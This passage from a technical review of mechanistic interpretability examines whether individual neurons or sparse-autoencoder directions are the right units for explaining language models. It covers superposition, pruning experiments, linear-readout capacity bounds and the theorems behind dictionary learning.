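By that argument, no coordinate of the residual stream should stand out. But in 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues drew attention to a few coordinates in large language models whose values are far larger than the rest. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* investigates why such coordinates arise. It rules out two possible causes, the normalization step that rescales the stream between blocks and the computer's rounding of numbers. It provisionally attributes the large values to Adam, the standard procedure for updating weights.

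Adam divides each entry of the gradient (the list of slopes that guides each training step) by a running measure of that entry's size. On the first step, the result is roughly the sign of each entry, so a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) produces a step in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient becomes (1, 0), the step is (1, 0), which is along the gradient. Plain gradient descent would move in the same direction in both coordinate systems. With Adam, the choice of coordinates affects training even where it makes no difference to the architecture. Caples points out that Anthropic arrived at this hypothesis by ruling out alternatives, which is weaker evidence than seeing the effect disappear under a different optimizer.

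If Adam is responsible, a coordinate can be special without representing a feature, and a search that treats large values as a sign of meaning would pick out an artefact of training. The case for treating MLP neurons as meaningful axes is stronger because the network computes with each one separately, but each neuron still needs to be checked.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Early checks counted against this view because many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

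In 2019, Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found a group of connected neurons in InceptionV1 in which a car detector appeared to pass its signal to neurons for dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network had stored the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later layers could recover it.

In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer language model on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The same year, OpenAI researchers used language models to explain neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by their most generous measure. Much of the field then turned to sparse autoencoders.

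*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemanticity does not by itself establish superposition. A network could store two features in two neurons along the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both neurons would respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap or outnumber the neurons. Nonlinearly represented features can also make neurons look polysemantic. Some neurons might appear to mix unrelated things only because the observer has misjudged what they detect.

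### Cammarata's rereading of the vision evidence

The last of these possibilities is the main argument of Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, previously started OpenAI's neuron project and co-discovered the car circuit. In the essay, he withdraws the conclusions drawn from both.

The Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网 (Leiphone, 2026) describes in *推翻一切！* how the interpretation of the two famous examples changed. Researchers used to study a neuron by having an algorithm synthesize the image that activated it most. InceptionV1's training photographs contain many dogs and cats, so the synthetic images tended to include fur and whiskers whether or not the neuron's activation depended on them. Cammarata's team kept the synthesis closer to the way real images activate the network and also looked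 at what lowered the neuron's value. They found that the cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat, and responds negatively to round things such as balls and wheels.

On this account, the "dog" neurons in the car circuit detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera. A car seen from the front therefore activates them, and their output feeds both car and dog circuits in later layers. The team checked this by tracing gradients and removing connections. Cammarata adds that no later neuron extracts the supposed hidden car feature from the combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure that the superposition explanation requires. This refutes an influential example, but it is weaker evidence about networks whose circuits nobody has traced.

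The retrained models are better evidence for the positive claim. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata blames the architecture for overloading the later layers, and weak tools for making them look less interpretable than they were. In models of the same size, trained on the same data but with newer architectural improvements to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Retraining the original design still produced messy deep layers, which suggests that the improvement did not come from the new tools alone.

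Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If networks use superposition when short of neurons, these neurons should have mixed unrelated things instead. In a harsher test that Leiphone reports, the team cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still readable, and one, for curves and rings, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

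That result fits poorly with a simple version of superposition, but it may not contradict the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which features overlapped only when they were rare, because curves appear in nearly every photograph. A layer compressed that much might keep a few broad detectors under either theory, so a test with rare features would distinguish the theories better.

### Recursive generalization and the language-model audit

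Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain the neurons that still look polysemantic. In this process, a neuron extends its responses from one thing to a related thing, and then from that to another. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

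Under superposition, a neuron would combine features because they rarely occur together, so knowing one feature would reveal little about the others. Under recursive generalization, a neuron's features are related through its history, and an observer could trace them using copies of the model saved during training.

Cammarata also audited Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. The audit examined neuron "poles", where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. By a preliminary estimate, about 90% of the poles do one main job, though many of these also respond to a few neighbouring things. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Neurons in many current models have two poles because they multiply two weighted sums of the residual stream, after passing one through a nonlinear function called the gate. The product can be strongly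 positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others.

The contrast between 1.7% and 90% is less dramatic than it looks, because the two figures come from different models and different tests. The unit of counting also changed, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative now counts as two clean poles. This is reasonable, since later layers can distinguish the two jobs by the sign of the activation, but it raises the score.

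### Pruning, prediction and simulation

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, reports the experiments that Cammarata's essay lacked. The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts.

They first set the weakest activations to zero. Removing 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later computation came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

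Next they asked what the neurons contribute when strongly active. For each neuron, they traced which earlier components drove it and which later components used its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all the causal effect. Grouping by causes and effects is better than checking whether the passages that activate a neuron look alike, because passages about different subjects can require the same computation.

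Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether they could use the descriptions to make predictions. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents also wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

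These tests differ in difficulty. Anyone who knows that the neuron has something to do with Colorado can easily tell a passage about Colorado from random text, even if the neuron responds only to Colorado's weather. Simulation is harder because it requires using the description to predict how strongly the neuron activates at each token. Writing a passage that activates the neuron more strongly than any example already seen is perhaps the most convincing test, since a description that only summarized those examples would give little help.

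The sparsity result holds up less well outside the original setting. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In each of four families of ordinary (dense) models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number needed rose, because the total number of neurons grew faster than the share fell.

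| Model family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the 7.8% of activations they kept excludes an unpruned expert that is active on every token. Including that expert, inneratom-ai puts the share at about 18% under the same rule, or 12% when all active neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router sending similar tokens to the same expert. A standard clustering method applied to the same tokens made the neurons look almost as selective. Nobody has yet run that check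 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

Describing individual neurons is therefore only part of explaining a prediction, even if each one is easy to describe. In the largest Gemma 3 model, a prediction involves more than a quarter of a million neurons.

### What a neuron writes

A neuron also affects the model's output, because whenever it is active it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that earlier work misjudged neurons by looking only at what activates them. Judged by its inputs, one neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is polysemantic, since it is active for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. But its output has a single simple meaning.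 In both cases it makes the model more likely to produce "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second finding is compatible with a residual stream that has no built-in axes, because every layer adds to the same stream, so a direction can keep its meaning across layers without lying along any coordinate.

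Their finding also shows how the neuron view could coexist with superposition. A large model has far more neurons in total than its residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors they write to the stream cannot all be at right angles. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the pressure to compress is greatest, but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, neurons could be the right coordinates for an MLP block but no help in choosing coordinates for the stream that connects the blocks.

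### How a new feature would show up

On this view, a new feature changes what existing neurons respond to, as when the "iy" neuron began to respond to "do it yourself". Cammarata also describes differentiation, in which a smaller network has one general car neuron and a larger network has several neurons for particular kinds of car. This evidence compares networks of different sizes, so it does not show one neuron's role splitting during training.

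One practical advantage of neurons is that the same neuron exists in every saved copy of the model, so an observer can compare its behaviour before and after a period of training without fitting anything. This approach seems to suit fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, because Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had.

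A neuron's label can go out of date even though the neuron remains a fixed axis. Someone who labelled the neuron "iy" and never checked it again would have missed both of its later extensions. Descriptions work best for strong activations, but concentrating on those can make new features harder to find, because an extension may well begin as a weak response. In Cammarata's example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates, more weakly, for other voyages and steam engines. If neurons start to acquire new features through such responses, a method that discards the weakest 92% of activations could miss those features in their early stages.

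### Sampled text, thresholds and spread-out features

All of these percentages depend on the text that researchers chose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that an explanation should be judged by how well it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and on attempts to get round a model's safety training. The objection is serious for new features, which may be rare. Suppose that all passages had similar losses before pruning, and that pruning doubled the loss on one passage in a hundred and had no effect on the rest. The average would rise by only 1%, well below the 2.9% that Tigges and colleagues reported. They partly answer the objection by writing text that activates neurons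 more strongly than anything in the corpus, but those texts start from features that the corpus had already revealed.

What counts as one job is also a matter of judgement. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on choices such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing, but considers the exact number unimportant compared with why things share a neuron. That is partly fair, but a loose enough description can cover almost anything. "V shape" is a good description of the cat-and-car neuron only if it correctly predicts the neuron's response to untested V shapes and to cats and cars without a V shape. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

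Features spread over many neurons are the hardest cases for this view. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components. Shone and Dunlap found something similar in recent language models, where making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Their result weakens a reply Cammarata might make, that AlexNet's old architecture is to blame. Shone and Dunlap are reassured, though, that the neurons involved generally represent related concepts.

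Readable neurons may be enough to explain a fact that researchers already know to look for, but they help less in noticing a new one. If training shifts an activation by a distance of 1 and spreads the shift evenly over 10,000 neurons, each neuron changes by only 0.01. Someone checking neurons one at a time could dismiss every change as noise, even though projecting onto the right direction would show the full shift.

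According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata concedes that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The article also quotes several sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people currently understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

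The network that learned addition modulo 23 shows why combinations of neurons can matter even when each neuron has an exact one-line description. Each neuron carries a wave of one frequency, but locating *x* + *y* on the circle takes at least two neurons with different phases. Someone could label each of the 512 neurons correctly without noticing that together they represent a circle.

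## The view that features are a fixed set of directions

Many researchers look for features that exist only in combinations of neurons by replacing the neuron axes with a fixed list of directions that can point anywhere in the space.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Suppose an input *x* produces the activation *f*(*x*) in a space of *d* dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, this activation is a weighted sum of feature directions:

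*f*(*x*) = Σ *z*ᵢ(*x*)*a*ᵢ, or *f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*) for short.

Here *a*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *z*ᵢ(*x*) is the feature's value for input *x*. In the short form, *A* is a table with the *M* directions as its columns, and *z*(*x*) is the list of *M* values. The hypothesis usually also assumes that there are more features than dimensions (*M* > *d*) and that *z*(*x*) is sparse, with at most *K* non-zero values for any one input. For example, a headline about a Wimbledon final might involve tennis, England and two famous players, but almost none of the other things a language model can recognize.

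"Linear" describes only how features map to activations. Elhage and colleagues point out that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, like exclusive-or.

Several findings support the hypothesis. In word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Linear readouts recover many properties of a text, and adding a suitable direction to a language model's activations can change its behaviour predictably. These findings are good evidence that many features have directions. The equation is a stronger claim because it implies that all features have directions and that together they account for the whole activation.

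*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation, given by the equation above, describes how the network writes features into an activation. Linear accessibility means that a linear readout can recover each feature's value.

A network can write a feature along one vector and read it with another. Suppose it writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). Projecting onto the cat direction gives the cat value plus 0.6 times the happy value. The readout weights (1, −0.75) remove this interference because they give 1 for the cat direction and 0 for the happy one. Such weights exist for any two features in two dimensions unless their directions are the same or opposite. With more features than dimensions, no set of linear readouts can remove all the interference.

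### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case of superposition. Two independent features, *z*₁ and *z*₂, each equal 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. A layer with a single neuron stores both as *h* = *z*₁ − *z*₂, which gives them opposite directions. ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is then used to read them out. ReLU(*h*) estimates *z*₁, and ReLU(−*h*) estimates *z*₂.

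| *z*₁, *z*₂ | Probability | *h* | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − *p*)² | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | *p*(1 − *p*) | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | *p*² | 0 | 0, 0 |

The readout is wrong only when both features are present, so the average squared error for each feature is *p*². Each feature has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the readout explains a fraction 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of it, which is 89% when *p* is 0.1 and 99% when *p* is 0.01. The best linear readout explains exactly half of the variance no matter how rare the features are, because *h* contains the first feature plus an independent disturbance of equal variance. A weak linear readout is therefore poor evidence that a layer lacks a feature.

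The network could instead store one feature perfectly and always guess 0 for the other, for a total error of *p*. Sharing the neuron gives a total error of 2*p*², which is lower whenever *p* is below one half. (If the network guesses the missing feature's average value, sharing wins only when *p* is below one third.)

When features share dimensions, the activation can lose information that no readout can recover. Suppose three directions lie in a plane at 120° to one another, so that each overlaps the others by −½. When only one feature is active, the readouts for the other two receive negative numbers, which ReLU sets to zero, so the readout is exact. When all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is active.

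### The minimum overlap

The overlap of two directions of length one is the signed length of the projection of one onto the other. For *M* such directions in *d* dimensions, the squared overlaps between different directions add up to at least *M*(*M* − *d*)/*d*, counting each pair twice.

This follows from arranging all the overlaps in an *M* by *M* table. Each direction overlaps itself by 1, so the diagonal adds up to *M*. The table's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions) also add up to *M*, and at most *d* of them are non-zero because the *M* directions lie in *d* dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest, at *M*²/*d*, when all *d* eigenvalues equal *M*/*d*. Subtracting *M* for the squared diagonal entries leaves *M*(*M* − *d*)/*d* for the overlaps between different directions.

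Eight features in four dimensions therefore have a total squared overlap of at least 8 × 4/4 = 8. There are 56 ordered pairs, so the average squared overlap is at least one seventh, which corresponds to an overlap of about 0.38.

The bound doesn't determine how the interference is distributed. Four pairs of opposite directions reach the minimum, with each feature overlapping one other feature completely and the rest not at all. Two sets of four perpendicular directions also reach it if each direction overlaps every member of the other set by ½ or −½. The first arrangement fails when the two features of a pair occur together, while the second gives every feature a little interference from four others. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, training produced opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity.

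A similar calculation shows a limit on linear readouts. If *M* features in *d* dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear readouts explain at most *d*/*M* of the variance on average. This limit is half for eight features in four dimensions, as it was for two features in one dimension, and about 3% for 131,072 features in 4,096 dimensions.

That figure is weaker evidence against linear accessibility than it seems, because it depends on a demanding standard of comparison. A feature that equals 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Measured by explained variance, a readout with a typical error of 0.1 does far worse than always guessing 0. Yet treating the feature as present whenever that readout exceeds 0.5 would rarely give the wrong answer.

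### Linear readouts and sparse recovery

Garg and colleagues measure capacity by a standard closer to this one. They look for a single set of linear readouts that recovers every feature's value to within an error ε, for every input with at most *K* active features. Their main result is that this takes a number of dimensions nearly proportional to *K*²:

- A width of order *K*² log *M* is enough.
- A width of at least order (*K*²/log *K*) log(*M*/*K*) is necessary, provided ε is larger than √5 *K*^(3/2)/√*M*.

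Both statements leave out constants that depend on ε.

For the first, the directions only need to overlap by less than ε/*K*, since *K* active features then change a readout by less than ε in total. For a million features, ten of them active and an error below 0.5, the calculation in the proof shows that random directions in about 25,800 dimensions suffice with 99% probability. Adding a second million features requires only about 1,100 more dimensions. Allowing twenty of the original million to be active instead of ten raises the total to about 103,000. The number of features active together therefore constrains a layer much more than the number it stores.

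The second statement is harder to prove because the network can use different vectors for writing and reading. The overlaps of every readout with every feature direction form a table whose diagonal entries are all close to 1, since each readout must recover its own feature. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that such a table needs many dimensions if all its other entries are small. So if *d* is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/*K*. Turán's theorem, a result about points joined by links, then implies that there are many such pairs, and that some readout receives this much interference from at least 2*K* features. At least *K* of these push the readout in the same direction, so an input with exactly *K* of those features active produces an error above ε.

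Adding a constant and a ReLU to each readout doesn't reduce the necessary width by more than a constant factor. If ReLU(*w*·*h* + *b*) is positive exactly when a feature is present, then a threshold on *w*·*h* alone separates the two cases. The one-neuron example doesn't contradict this, because its ReLU readout succeeded only on average. It failed when both features were active, and Garg and colleagues count every such failure.

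A readout that searches for the answer can work with far fewer dimensions. One method, from compressed sensing, recovers sparse signals from few measurements. Among all the lists of values that would produce the observed activation, it chooses the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. If *A* is suitable, this finds the exact list with a width of order *K* log(*M*/*K*). Doubling the number of active features then roughly doubles the required width instead of quadrupling it.

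A network can therefore contain features that could be recovered by a search but cannot be extracted by the next layer in one step. Such features affect the output only if some later layer can use them. Which features appear to exist depends partly on the method an observer uses to read them.

### Storing features and computing new ones

These results all concern features whose values already exist. To create a feature, a layer has to combine stored values, for example by computing whether two features are both present. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) that uses counting to distinguish creating features from working with existing ones.

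Suppose a network design must be able to report on any million pairs of features, in any specified order. Specifying one order of a million items takes about 18.5 million bits, which the network's weights must contain. At eight bits per weight, this requires at least 2.3 million weights, or a square matrix about 1,500 wide. In general, with fixed depth and precision, a layer of width *d* can compute at most on the order of *d*²/log *d* such outputs, whereas the number of sparse features it can store grows exponentially with *d*. This limit applies to a design that must handle every order, so one particular set of outputs may need far fewer weights.

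There is less evidence about whether networks learn through training to compute more features than they have neurons. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, a network with 50 hidden neurons had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. It beat a baseline that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the others. Later work traced the advantage to a side effect of the set-up, which mixed the inputs together, and found that it disappeared without the mixing. When researchers then replaced squared error with fourth-power error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, a network without the mixing learned to spread each feature over five to seven shared neurons. Neural networks can therefore learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on small changes to the task or the measure of error.

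The survey also reports that in suitable random networks with one hidden layer, a linear readout can recover whether any given pair of input features is present. An observer could therefore find thousands of these combinations in a network that had learned nothing, so finding one in a trained network is weak evidence that training produced it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Even if the hypothesis is right, an observer knows only the activations, not the directions *A* or the values *z*(*x*). A sparse autoencoder estimates both the directions and the values. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses a version with four parts.

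The encoder gives each atom a score for an activation *h*:

*s* = ReLU(*E*(*h* − *b*)),

where *E* has one row of weights per atom and *b* is a learned offset. The sparsity rule, called TopK, keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives a sparse list *ẑ*. The decoder rebuilds the activation as

*ĥ* = *Dẑ* + *b*,

where the columns of *D*, each of length one, are the atoms. The loss is the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*, averaged over many activations. Backpropagation adjusts *E*, *D* and *b* to reduce it.

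For example, suppose a dictionary in the plane has three atoms 120° apart, with the first at (1, 0) and the second at (−0.5, 0.87). The encoder uses the same directions with zero offset, and TopK keeps one atom per activation. For the activation (0.9, 0.1), the projections onto the atoms are 0.9, −0.36 and −0.54. ReLU removes the negative ones, and TopK keeps the first. The reconstruction is (0.9, 0), leaving a residual of (0, 0.1) and a squared error of 0.01.

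Some atoms stop being active early in training and, without intervention, never become active again. Peng and colleagues treat an atom as dead if it has not been active for 512 batches of training data. They add a term to the loss that trains up to 32 dead atoms at a time to rebuild whatever the others missed. According to Shi and colleagues, as many as 90% of atoms in large dictionaries can die without such measures. A dictionary for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million atoms, of which about 12 million were in use.

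Training determines the directions, but researchers decide in advance where in the network to collect activations, which texts to use, how many atoms to allow and how many can be active together. The number of atoms is therefore a setting, and researchers can't infer from it alone how many features the network has. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms on the same activations, with *k* between 32 and 128. Each of these dictionaries produces reconstructions, even if its size is far from the true number of features.

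Other versions mainly change the sparsity rule. The original design added a penalty proportional to the sum of the values instead of setting a fixed limit on active atoms. This penalty shrinks the values. If one matching atom with value *z* rebuilds an activation of size 1, the loss is (1 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is smallest at *z* = 1 − λ/2, so λ = 0.2 reduces a correct value of 1 to 0.9. Gated autoencoders avoid this by computing separately whether an atom is active and how strongly. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each atom. BatchTopK limits the total number of active atoms across a batch of inputs, so complicated inputs can use more atoms than simple ones.

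Squared error is also a choice, and it favours dictionaries that describe whatever varies most in the activations, whether or not the network uses it. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues cite, an ordinary sparse autoencoder placed 593 atoms near a single high-variance direction that had almost no effect on the network's output. A version that also accounted for effects on the output placed two atoms there.

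### Good reconstructions and correct directions

A low reconstruction error doesn't prove that the atoms are the network's features. Any *d* linearly independent directions can perfectly reconstruct every activation in a *d*-dimensional space if a reconstruction can use all of them, with coefficients of either sign. Limiting the number of active atoms rules out most alternatives, but only under suitable conditions.

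*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two difficulties. First, if the atoms overlap too much in combination, several sparse lists could produce the same activation, and researchers do not know whether trained autoencoders avoid this. Second, recovering the sparse values is hard even when the dictionary is known, and an encoder that takes one weighted sum per atom may be too simple to do it.

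Some theoretical results are discouraging. Cui and colleagues, in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, solved for the optimal autoencoder in a simplified setting and found that it generally fails to recover the true features in full unless those features are extremely sparse. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats many versions of the method as one optimization problem and explains dead atoms and other familiar failures as consequences of that problem. It also introduces a benchmark with known features to measure recovery. Because the benchmark follows the linear representation hypothesis by design, it can test whether a method finds linear features but not whether real networks have them.

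### Atomic features and the uniqueness theorem

Peng and colleagues (October 2026) offer the strongest current theory in favour of the method. They start from one postulate, a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis. Under this postulate, there are *M* directions *A* and, for every input *x*, a list of non-negative values *z*(*x*), at most *K* of them non-zero, such that *f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*) exactly. They call the entries of *z* atomic features.

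The postulate also includes a geometric condition. For some fixed number γ above zero, every list *v* with at most 2*K* non-zero entries must satisfy

length of *Av* ≥ γ × length of *v*.

The condition uses 2*K* because the difference between two lists with *K* nonzero entries each can have up to 2*K* nonzero entries. If two different lists produced the same activation, their difference would produce zero, which the condition forbids. The three directions at 120° meet the condition when *K* is 1 but not when *K* is 2, because all three add up to zero.

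Their first theorem concerns rival dictionaries that describe every activation exactly and satisfy the same kind of geometric condition. It requires the features to be "rich", which means roughly that every combination of *K* features occurs, in sufficiently varied proportions. Then three things follow:

- No rival can use fewer than *K* atoms for every input.
- A rival with the same *M* and *K* has the same atoms, perhaps in a different order.
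- A rival with fewer than *M* atoms must use at least 2*K* of them for some inputs.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the last point with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word whenever both are present. But to describe a tree without a sidewalk, this person also needs a word like "nosidewalk". The new vocabulary is no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and it takes two words instead of one to describe a tree on its own.

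The example also shows why the theorem needs rich features. If 90 days out of 100 have both a tree and a sidewalk and the other ten have only a tree, describing them all takes 190 words with the ordinary vocabulary and only 110 with the invented one. The invented word fails because a scene with *K* − 1 other features and a lone tree would need *K* + 1 words, one more than the limit. If no such scene ever occurred, the theorem would not rule out "sidewalktree".

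The proof first shows that the span of any *K* true directions lies inside the span of some *k* rival atoms, where *k* is the rival's limit on active atoms. Otherwise, finitely many smaller spaces would have to cover the first span, which is impossible. When the rival has the same *M* and *K*, these spans match one for one. If two sets of *K* true directions share exactly one member, their spans intersect only along that direction. The corresponding rival sets must then also share exactly one atom, and it must lie along the same direction.

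To rule out a smaller rival, the argument links each true direction to every rival atom needed to rebuild it. If the rival's limit is below 2*K*, any group of up to *K* true directions is linked to fewer than 2*K* rival atoms. Any group of up to 2*K* true directions is also linked to at least as many rival atoms as it has members, because fewer atoms could not span the same space. Peng and colleagues prove that, given these two facts, every true direction can be assigned its own rival atom. The rival must therefore have at least *M* atoms, so it cannot be smaller.

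The theorem does not exclude rival dictionaries that have more than *M* atoms and use *K* or more of them at a time. A researcher who doesn't know *M* could easily train one.

### The recovery principle

Exact dictionaries are out of reach in practice, because *M* is unknown and probably enormous. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs in which feature *i* is active, and number the features from most to least common. For a dictionary with *m* atoms, define the tail mass as the combined frequency of the features that would not fit:

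*T*(*m*) = *p*ₘ₊₁ + *p*ₘ₊₂ + …, up to the last feature.

Suppose the dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. Then it recovers every feature for which

*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*).

Here "recovers" means that some atom matches the feature in direction and is active on the same inputs, to within a required closeness. The constant *C* depends on *K*, γ and that closeness, but not on *m* or *M*. As the dictionary grows, the tail mass shrinks and rarer features meet the condition, while common ones continue to meet it. A small dictionary should therefore contain real features that reappear in every larger one. Researchers can test this prediction on trained models.

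The proof starts with a dictionary made of the *m* most common features. This dictionary makes errors only when a feature outside it is active, so its average squared error is at most *K* × *T*(*m*). The learned dictionary's error is at most a constant factor larger. If a feature is common compared with that error, the learned dictionary must accurately reconstruct most inputs that contain it.

The main difficulty is that the dictionary might use one set of atoms for some inputs and a different set for others that contain the same features. The geometric condition prevents this by requiring nearby activations to have nearly equal lists of values, so an atom that is strongly active for one activation stays active for all those close to it. Repeating the argument *K* times finds a region in which the same *K* atoms rebuild every activation, and the space those atoms span must nearly coincide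 with the space of the true features. Feature *i* is the only feature shared by all the well-rebuilt combinations that contain it, since every other feature is missing from at least one of them, and the corresponding sets of atoms share exactly one atom.

A third theorem covers hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "dog" is active only when a general one such as "animal" is too. A large enough dictionary still recovers when each feature is active, but it may get the direction of the specific one wrong. If *a*₁ is the direction for "animal" and *a*₂ the direction for "dog", then for any λ

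*z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ = (*z*₁ + λ*z*₂)*a*₁ + *z*₂(*a*₂ − λ*a*₁).

Both sides use two atoms and are active for the same inputs, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them for any λ above zero. An atom can therefore be active for the right inputs and still be the wrong direction to change in an experiment.

### How much the theorems guarantee

AI helped to prove the final versions of these theorems, and Peng and colleagues checked them in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so their correctness is not in doubt. But the recovery guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the *i*-th feature falls as 1/*i*², the tail mass is proportional to about 1/*m*, and the condition becomes *i* ≤ √(*m*/*C*). Even if *C* were 1, the guarantee for a dictionary with 4,096 atoms would cover only the 64 most common features. If frequencies fall as 1/*i*, as those of words and tokens roughly do, the tail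 is much heavier. A dictionary with *M*/2 atoms would then not be guaranteed to contain even the most common feature if *C* were above about 1.5.

The value of *C* in the proof is far larger than that, exceeding 10¹⁹ even with *K* = 2 and the most favourable values for everything else. The theorem shows that a threshold exists and does not depend on the size of the dictionary, but it can't be used to determine how many atoms in a real dictionary are correct. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and in simulations with known features their autoencoders recovered a much larger share than the bound guarantees.

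The theory also assumes that the autoencoder's training reaches a nearly optimal error, that the learned atoms satisfy the geometric condition, and that the limit on active atoms equals the true *K*. The simulations suggest some tolerance for a wrong *K*. The theory allows any function to be used to select the active atoms, while a sparse autoencoder must select them using one weighted sum per atom.

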